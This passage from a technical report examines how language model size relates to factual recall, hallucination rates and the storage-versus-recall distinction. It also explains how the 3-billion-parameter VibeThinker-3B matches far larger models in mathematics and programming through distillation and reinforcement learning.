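| Pythia | 160 million | 13% | 12 billion | 53% |
| Qwen3 (before post-training) | 0.6 billion | 28% | 14 billion | 64% |

Average accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size for Pythia and 26 for Qwen3, but it differed widely between kinds of fact. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more got at least 85% of capitals and official languages right. All the GPT-2 models, and every Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, scored zero on the authors of books. Most of the improvement above 1.4 billion parameters therefore came from the less common facts.

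The amount of training text mattered less than one might expect. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the Pythia models saw, yet the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 11 points higher than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The best base model in Mistral's Ministral-3 family, whose models have at most 14 billion parameters, reached 78% with a reported 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The quality and selection of the text probably explain some of these differences, but the study did not test that.

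Fouilhé and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact. For example, they told the models that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Small models often repeated the false statement, in some cases because they had not memorised the answer. This matters for systems that supply a model with documents, since a large model may be less likely to accept a correction.

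In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers also won out noticeably more often for countries that people write about a lot. The effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store facts about even the rarer countries so firmly that frequency stops mattering, or that their frequency counts, which came from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, may not match the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. The first explanation would fit the capacity experiments, in which a fact was safely stored after enough exposures and further ones added little, since even the least-mentioned country appears in a great many documents.

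### Rare facts with more than one documented answer

Sources sometimes disagree about a fact, and a model may have seen one version far more often than the other. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements to test recall of rarer material. They searched web pages that developers' quality filters normally throw out, found pairs that answered the same question differently, and kept those where independent sources supported both answers. One question asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions, which models answer without consulting any documents.

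A response that contains nothing false shows complete recall if it includes every documented answer and partial recall if it includes only some. Any other response is a failure. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.48% complete recall. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, had the highest rate of the 32 models, at 52.38%.

| Model | Total parameters | At least one answer | All answers |
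|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 18.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 48.7% | 9.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 35.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 75.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 91.5% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 96.1% | 32.0% |
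| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 97.6% | 52.4% |

The "at least one answer" column is closer to what people normally mean by knowing a fact. In many of these disagreements, one of the sources is wrong, or nearly so, and a model that gives only the correct answer counts as having partial recall. The small models do much better by this measure, averaging 38%, and the large ones recall nearly everything. The material is also less obscure than its origin in discarded web pages suggests, because Pan and colleagues kept only facts they could confirm elsewhere.

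Both measures rise with each increase in model size within the Qwen3.5 family, but size predicts them less well across families. Qwen3.5-9B had slightly better complete recall than Gemma 4 31B, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than a Qwen model a quarter of its size, although it had led all the others on scholarly references. A ranking of large models by knowledge therefore depends on which facts the test covers.

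Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in their web collection supported each answer. Here too, as expected, models failed less often when more documents supported the more common answer. They were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. An increase of one standard deviation in that support went with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete recall. By subject, average complete recall ranged from 39% for people, organisations and events to 6% for consumer products and services.

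Thinking had mixed effects in both studies. On ElephantBench, it raised complete recall by 13 points for gpt-oss-120b and by up to 4 points for the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. On scholarly references, thinking instead helped the smaller model, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11, and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.29 to 0.21.

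### Knowing less and making things up

The tests above mostly do not account for a model's ability to decline when it does not know an answer. Smith and colleagues told their models to provide ten references and no commentary, so a model that knew only three had little choice but to invent the rest. Their results show how much small models know, but not whether they are more likely than large models to invent answers when they are free to decline.

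AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team used leading models' answers to make sure they were hard enough. In one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. Models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

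If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, then

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a),

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. Only three of the 36 models in the original study scored above zero.

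*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that larger open models tended to be more accurate, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 ahead of the smaller ones. The hallucination rate did not follow the same order. Llama 3.1 405B scored better on the benchmark's index than the larger Kimi K2 models because it gave fewer wrong answers when it did not know. Among closed models, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. A tiny model could have a hallucination rate of zero if it declined every question it could not answer correctly.

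In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that models had come to answer too easily and questions it had published, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

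Accuracy and hallucination rate have little to do with each other, as two mid-sized open models show. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists an accuracy of 17.3% and a hallucination rate of 28.6% for a model with 27 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists 18.4% and 86.3% for one with 25 billion. The models are nearly the same size and answer about as many questions correctly, but Gemma gives three times as many wrong answers. The table converts these rates into answers per 1,000 questions and adds two large models from Moonshot, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on the original questions.

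| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Current | 173 | 237 | 590 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Current | 184 | 704 | 112 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Original | 330 | 261 | 409 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 460 | 275 | 265 |

From Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3, accuracy rose from 33% to 46% and the hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%, but the number of wrong answers hardly changed. Kimi K3 guessed at a larger share of the questions it could not answer, though there were fewer of those questions.

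Accuracy depends mainly on what a model has stored, while the hallucination rate depends on how often it declines to answer when it should. Developers can change the hallucination rate in post-training, so they can train a small model to decline when it lacks the answer without making it larger. Jackson and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to tests that do not penalise wrong answers, since a guess can then only raise the score. At the same hallucination rate, however, a small model makes more errors because it lacks more of the answers. If the rate is 50%, a model that can answer 17% of questions correctly gets 41.5% of all questions wrong, while a model that can answer 68% gets 16% wrong. The small model would have to decline far more often to make as few errors as the large one.

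SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, has 1,000 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. They are a corrected selection from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test. The main score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. A small model can raise this score by declining to answer when it is unsure, but a model that declines nearly every question still scores badly because it gives so few correct answers.

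## Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Tests like AA-Omniscience count both as errors. Only the first kind of error is clearly a matter of size, because storing a fact takes parameters. Better training or more thinking might help a model recall a stored fact without adding parameters.

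### Telling storage from recall

To separate the two, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and ran 13 models on it. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original context, and known if the model can answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. The model attempts each task eight times, and its grade is

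g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

The model passes a task if g is above 0.5. Partly correct and evasive answers do not count.

One of the team's examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Two tasks test whether the model has encoded this fact. In one, the model gets the source passage up to the club's name and must continue it. The other replaces the passage's last sentence with a question. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task. The model then answers four questions without the passage. Two are differently worded direct questions about where Oasis first played, and two are reverse questions about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as known only if the model answers all four correctly.

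Suppose a model continues the passage correctly in seven of eight attempts, for a grade of 0.875. On the two questions that ask for the club, it answers correctly in eight and six attempts (1.0 and 0.75), but on the two that ask for the band, it does so in three and two (0.375 and 0.25). The fact is then encoded but not known. If the model passes all four questions once it is allowed to think, the fact counts as recalled with thinking. Otherwise it is a recall failure. An encoding failure is a fact that is neither encoded nor known, even with thinking.

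These definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because passing one task out of two is easier than passing four out of four. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would encode 96% of facts and know 41%, even if recall were no harder than reproduction. In practice, a model that passes one task on a fact tends to pass the others, which reduces the exaggeration. A gap also remains in a fairer comparison, where GPT-5 failed the direct questions alone on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

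### What larger models gain

Google's Gemma 3 models show how the results change with size. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category. It leaves out the facts, at most 1% per model, that a model had not encoded but still answered with thinking.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
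| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |

Encoding failures fall from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures make up a growing share of errors, from 13% in the smallest Gemma model to 58% in the largest and 87% in Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but with thinking turned off they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

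Larger Gemma models seem to recall a larger share of the facts they encode. Dividing the facts that each model recalls directly by those it encodes, using results from Calderon and colleagues, gives 6%, 24%, 37% and 47%, from smallest model to largest. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can recall. Recall failures stay near a third of all facts from 4 billion parameters upwards because larger models keep encoding new facts that they can't yet recall. Size may not be the only cause of the improvement, since Google also trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text.

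Small and large models fail on rare facts for different reasons. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B had a much wider gap in encoding, so they often lacked the rare facts.

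### Facts that work in only one direction

Many recall failures come from the reverse questions. The larger models missed only those questions for 40% to 50% of the facts counted as not known. Berglund, Tong and colleagues first described this effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a question followed the order of the training sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name 97% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave only the description, it never gave the right name. The 350-million-parameter version also scored near zero in reverse, so size made no difference. But the models could easily reverse a statement if it was in the prompt.

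GPT-4 shows the same pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reverse questions.

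Calderon and colleagues argue that when models fail reverse questions, the problem is recall rather than storage, because the models answered reverse questions about as well as direct ones, or better, when they could choose from four answers. But a multiple-choice question also supplies the names, so a model that sees Oasis among the options can check it in the direction it learned, from the band to the club, without having stored any link from the club to the band.

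Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in gave 86% and 45% accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never required the model to predict the name that comes first. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also far apart, with no sign of a common representation. Lu and colleagues also found that learning a fact in both directions took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. If large models work the same way, some apparent recall failures occur because the model never stored the fact in the direction being tested. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied newly taught facts in models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their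 results may not apply to what a large model learns in pre-training.

### Answers that go wrong at the first word

Another way to look for stored facts is to give the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and counted only answers of two or more tokens. The first token corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the models, with no clear trend by size. It corrected a smaller share in the three weakest models, which all have 1 billion parameters or fewer.

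The first token also gives the model a clue, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely, such as "L" for London. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models evidently had some information about the answer, but probably not enough to explain all the corrected errors.

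An earlier study by much the same team, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), suggests that near misses make up a larger share of errors in larger models. It counted wrong answers for which the model had given at least 20% probability to a first token of the correct answer. These made up 16% of the errors in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 47% in one with 70 billion. However, in about four-fifths of these cases the model chose a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", so it may never have stored the right answer. Cases in which the model chose a different first token are better evidence of a stored fact, and in the Llama models they rose only from 3% of errors at 1 billion parameters to 10% at 70 billion.

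### Why thinking helps

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question takes only one step, though the reason is less clear than in mathematics. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

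Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two reasons why thinking helps models recall facts. The first is that thinking gives the model extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler, which contained no information. Real thinking gave 27.9%. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

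The second reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. The model then answered correctly. On both of their question sets, related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

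Recalling related facts while thinking can lead a model to a wrong answer if it invents some of those facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, but only 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

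Of the three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the weakest, Qwen3-32B, gained the most from thinking relative to its accuracy without it. This doesn't show that small models gain more than large ones, because Qwen3-32B is mid-sized and a relative measure favours models that start from a low score. In the Gemma 3 family, thinking recovered a larger share of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly as size increased, from 4% at 1 billion parameters to 21% at 27 billion. Google had not trained these models to think, so the team prompted them to reason step by step, which also made their answers less consistent.

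Small models can benefit from thinking if they have the training and the facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) measured three open models' accuracy on the trivia questions in TriviaQA with thinking on and off. Thinking added 14.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and 13.7 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, but only 0.9 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which started at 12%. On ElephantBench, thinking slightly lowered complete recall in the Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

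### Whether better recall can replace size

Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains in factual accuracy "may rely less on scaling" and more on using stored facts better. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how far training alone can improve recall. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

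| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.6% | 49.6% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the 72-billion-parameter model did without it, so better recall reduced the size needed for a given score. But the largest model also improved, and its lead over the smallest grew from 13 points to 15.

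The training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they already gave occasionally. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question before training. Among the questions that a model initially failed, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. Within 256 attempts, the models without this training could produce most of the answers that the trained models gave on the first attempt.

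Neither this training nor a similar method helped much with harder facts. On SimpleQA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.2% before training and 3.9% after. The model may have given too few correct answers for the training to reward. Ma and Hewitt avoided that problem by training gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, where it was often right. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60% to 70%, but its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Models of that size probably lack many of the SimpleQA facts, or store them too weakly for either method to recover.

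The near-complete encoding in frontier models may also be specific to Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in their training text, and they dropped facts for which a web search gave more than one answer. They caution that their results may not hold for other sources. Smith and colleagues found that models tended to recall scholarly references less well on rarer topics, whatever the model's size. They did not test whether more context would help the models recall the missing references, so the models may have stored some of them too.

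Even with perfect recall, small models would lag behind larger ones on Wikipedia's facts. Gemma 3 4B would recall 43% of the facts in WikiProfile, while GPT-5 already recalls 62% without thinking. Perfect recall would help a mid-sized model much more, bringing Gemma 3 27B to 76% and matching GPT-5.2 with thinking. To catch up, a small model would have to store more of the facts. That may not always take more parameters, since even a small model may have room for Wikipedia's facts, but its training data would have to repeat the rarer ones far more often.

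## How small models match large ones in mathematics and programming

A small model can't recall a fact it never stored, but a mathematics problem usually states most of the facts needed to solve it, and the solver has to work out the rest. In June 2026, researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a dense model with 3 billion parameters. It scores about as well as models more than 200 times its size on several tests of mathematics and programming. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *VibeThinker-3B* and propose a hypothesis about which abilities need many parameters.

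The table gives percentages from their report. AIME26 is the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems with whole-number answers. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 short-answer problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench v6 and OJBench consist of contest programming problems, and a program runs each solution against test cases. GPQA-Diamond differs from the others because its multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science test knowledge as well as reasoning.

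| Model | Total parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
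| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

AIME26 now barely distinguishes these models, because one problem is worth 3.3 points and all the large models in the table score between 91 and 96. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because it is harder and longer. With 400 problems, the standard error of a score near 76% is about 2 points. VibeThinker scores 1.9 points below DeepSeek V3.2, which could be due to chance, but it also scores 5 to 7 points below GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which probably isn't. These large models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

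VibeThinker owes most of its score to training after pre-training. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on the 2025 examination, AIME25, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the series that includes VibeThinker's base model. The ordinary instruction-tuned version with 3 billion parameters solved none of the 30 problems with a standard prompt and one when prompted to reason step by step. The 14-billion-parameter version solved four or five. VibeThinker-3B averages 91.4% on the same examination. Its different training recipe added about 90 points, compared with 10 to 17 from using nearly five times as many parameters.

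### Worked solutions from stronger models

The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba specialised for programming. They collected mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with test cases, then rewrote them into many new problems by combining concepts and changing conditions. The new problems had no answer key, so the team had strong teacher models solve each one several times and took the most common answer as correct.

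For each problem they kept several worked solutions, including the teachers' reasoning. They removed solutions with wrong answers, code that failed its tests, badly posed problems, and anything that shared strings of words with the benchmarks they planned to use. The 3-billion-parameter model then trained on these solutions in two stages. The first stage used the whole collection five times. The second used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's previous model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

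During both stages, the team saved copies of the model and tested how many problems each copy could solve given several tries. For each subject, they picked the copy that found the largest number of valid solutions, even if another copy did better on the first try. They then combined the parameters of the chosen copies into one model. They wanted a variety of solutions because the next stage of training can only reinforce those the model already sometimes finds.

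### What a teacher's probabilities add

Distillation can teach more per token than ordinary text does, because a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, the target at each position is the single token that came next. If the student model gives that token a probability of p_S, its loss is −log p_S, and the other tokens in the vocabulary all count as equally wrong. In the full form of distillation, the loss at each position is

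L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for it and p_S(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a sentence begins "The bird settled on the", and the teacher gives "branch" 50%, "fence" 30%, "roof" 15% and everything else 5%. A web page contains only one of these continuations, so a student learning from web pages would need about 230 such sentences to estimate the 30% for "fence" to within 3 points. The teacher provides that figure directly. Its probabilities also show which alternatives are reasonable, such as "roof", and which aren't, such as "multiplication". In a worked solution, they might show that two different next steps would both lead to the answer. Developers often flatten the teacher's distribution before training so that less likely alternatives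 have more influence.

The full method requires the teacher's probabilities, and in its simplest form both models must use the same vocabulary. Xu and colleagues instead trained on text that the teachers wrote, which works with any model that produces text. The target is then a single token again, but the loss is the same on average, because if the teacher picks each token v with probability p_T(v), the expected value of −log p_S(v) is exactly the sum above. Individual samples are noisy, so training on several solutions to each problem brings the student closer to the teacher's full distribution. Removing the wrong solutions also makes the training text more accurate than the teacher.

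Text from a teacher rarely contains the mistakes that a weaker student makes, so the student gets little practice recovering from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher gives its own probabilities at each step. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Alibaba used this method after fine-tuning to train the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer with or without thinking. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

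### Practice at the edge of the model's ability

After learning from the teachers, VibeThinker was trained with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then programming, then science. It made several attempts at each problem, and a program checked them by comparing final answers or running the code. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, while the contrast between attempts is greatest when about half succeed.

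The team therefore gave such problems the most weight, using a method they call MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization. If a share p(q) of the attempts at problem q are correct, the weight is

w(q) = exp(−γ D(p(q) ‖ 0.5)).

D measures how far p(q) is from one half, and the positive number γ sets how much that distance lowers the problem's weight. If D is relative entropy, the usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and γ is 1, a problem the model solves in half of its attempts has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.88 if the model solves the problem in a quarter or three-quarters of attempts, and to 0.73 if it solves it in one-eighth or seven-eighths. With γ at 5, these last two weights are 0.52 and 0.21. Before each stage, the team removed the problems that the model always or never solved.

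The VibeThinker team trained VibeThinker-1.5B with a low token limit on its reasoning, then raised the limit in steps. With the larger model, a low initial limit led it to cut its reasoning short, and raising the limit later did not undo the damage. The team settled on starting with a limit of about 64,000 tokens.

A further stage of mathematics training then made the solutions shorter. It left the reward for wrong answers at 0 and shifted the reward for correct ones, normally 1, by

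0.2 × (s − s̄)/max|s − s̄|,

where s is 1 divided by the solution's length and s̄ is the average of s over the correct solutions to that problem. Three correct solutions of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would get rewards of 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The shifts add up to zero, so the model has a reason to prefer shorter solutions, but the average reward for the problem stays the same.

Training on one subject after another can erode what a model learned first. To repair this, the team used self-distillation: they collected correct solutions from the versions of the model saved after each subject and trained a single model on them. To choose the most useful solutions, they computed

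S = −(1/n) Σ log π(y_t),

where n is the number of tokens in the solution and π(y_t) is the probability that the student gives to each token given everything before it. A high S means that the student would have been unlikely to write that solution and so has more to learn from it. The team favoured solutions with middling to high scores and dropped the most extreme ones, which were often badly formatted. A last round of reinforcement learning covered instructions, and the finished model scored 93.4 on IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions.

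How much each step contributed is unknown. The machine learning researcher Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the team did not publish controlled comparisons for every stage or report the total computing time.

### Paying with computation instead of parameters

VibeThinker has few parameters but generates long outputs. Its team, which posts as WeiboAI on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, advises users there to allow 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for especially hard problems. A long chain of thinking lets the model do more computation and gives it a place to keep intermediate results.

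Writing out its reasoning also lets a model correct its mistakes. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and it succeeds 90% of the time. A larger model may make fewer mistakes at each step, but a small one that corrects enough of its own can reach the same final accuracy.

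The team raised VibeThinker's score further, from 94.3 to 97.1 on AIME26 and from 76.4 to 80.6 on IMO-AnswerBench, with a procedure called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model solves each problem 32 times, extracts five key claims from each solution and tries to refute them. A solution's reliability is the share of its claims that the model fails to refute, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim lowers it from 1 to 0.33 and two lower it to 0.08. The procedure then selects the answer whose solutions have the highest total reliability.

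Those higher scores take a lot of computation. Thirty-two attempts by a dense model with 3 billion parameters take as much arithmetic as one equally long attempt by a dense model with 96 billion, not counting the work of checking the claims. The small model still needs little memory, which matters most on a phone or laptop. A company that serves millions of users would save much less.

### The compression hypothesis

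Xu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that verifiable reasoning relies on a limited set of operations, such as searching for a solution, checking conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can reuse these operations across problems, so they should fit in few parameters. Open-domain knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, and the number of parameters needed to cover them grows roughly in proportion to how many there are.

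It is plausible that small models can match large ones in mathematics and programming because a short method can replace a huge number of stored answers. A table of the greatest common divisors of all pairs of whole numbers up to a million would have about 500 billion entries, but Euclid's method takes a few lines of code and works for any pair. Facts such as birthdays don't follow from such a rule, and models in the memory experiments learned unrelated facts far less accurately than related ones.

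But mathematics contains a good deal of knowledge too. Olympiad contestants learn hundreds of theorems and standard tricks, and programmers learn algorithms and data structures. The hypothesis holds only if this material is small compared with what a model stores about the world. Contest mathematics probably meets this condition, because a few thousand theorems easily fit into 3 billion parameters and come up often in training problems. Research mathematics may not meet it, because its literature is enormous.

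The team's main evidence for the knowledge half of the hypothesis comes from GPQA-Diamond. VibeThinker scores 70.2, or 72.9 with the claim-checking procedure, compared with 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, 87.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 91.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. It has no such deficit on AIME26, where it scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

Results from other small and mid-sized models make that gap harder to attribute to size. Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2 on GPQA-Diamond, 6 points more than VibeThinker, although it does much worse on mathematics and programming. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9, nearly matching DeepSeek V3.2. Part of VibeThinker's deficit may therefore come from its base model and from training that concentrated on contest problems. GPQA-Diamond also does not isolate knowledge, because it rewards reasoning and its four-option questions can be guessed correctly a quarter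 of the time. Tests of recall such as SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience would isolate knowledge much better, but the team's evaluation did not include one.

Results on OJBench count against the other half of the hypothesis. A program can check solutions to its problems, yet VibeThinker trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20.2. These gaps are nearly as large as those on GPQA-Diamond, which are 12.2 and 21.7 points. Either harder programming problems draw on knowledge that the small model lacks, or some kinds of verifiable reasoning do need more parameters.

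### What would refute it

If the hypothesis is right, and a developer trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, their scores on hard, new reasoning problems would level off at a modest size, while their recall of rare facts would keep rising. The hypothesis would be wrong if the reasoning scores rose as steadily as recall on a test where no model was close to the maximum score. It would also be wrong if a small model matched the largest ones on rare facts without search, but the measured limits on how many facts a parameter can hold make this very unlikely, so the reasoning scores are the more useful test.

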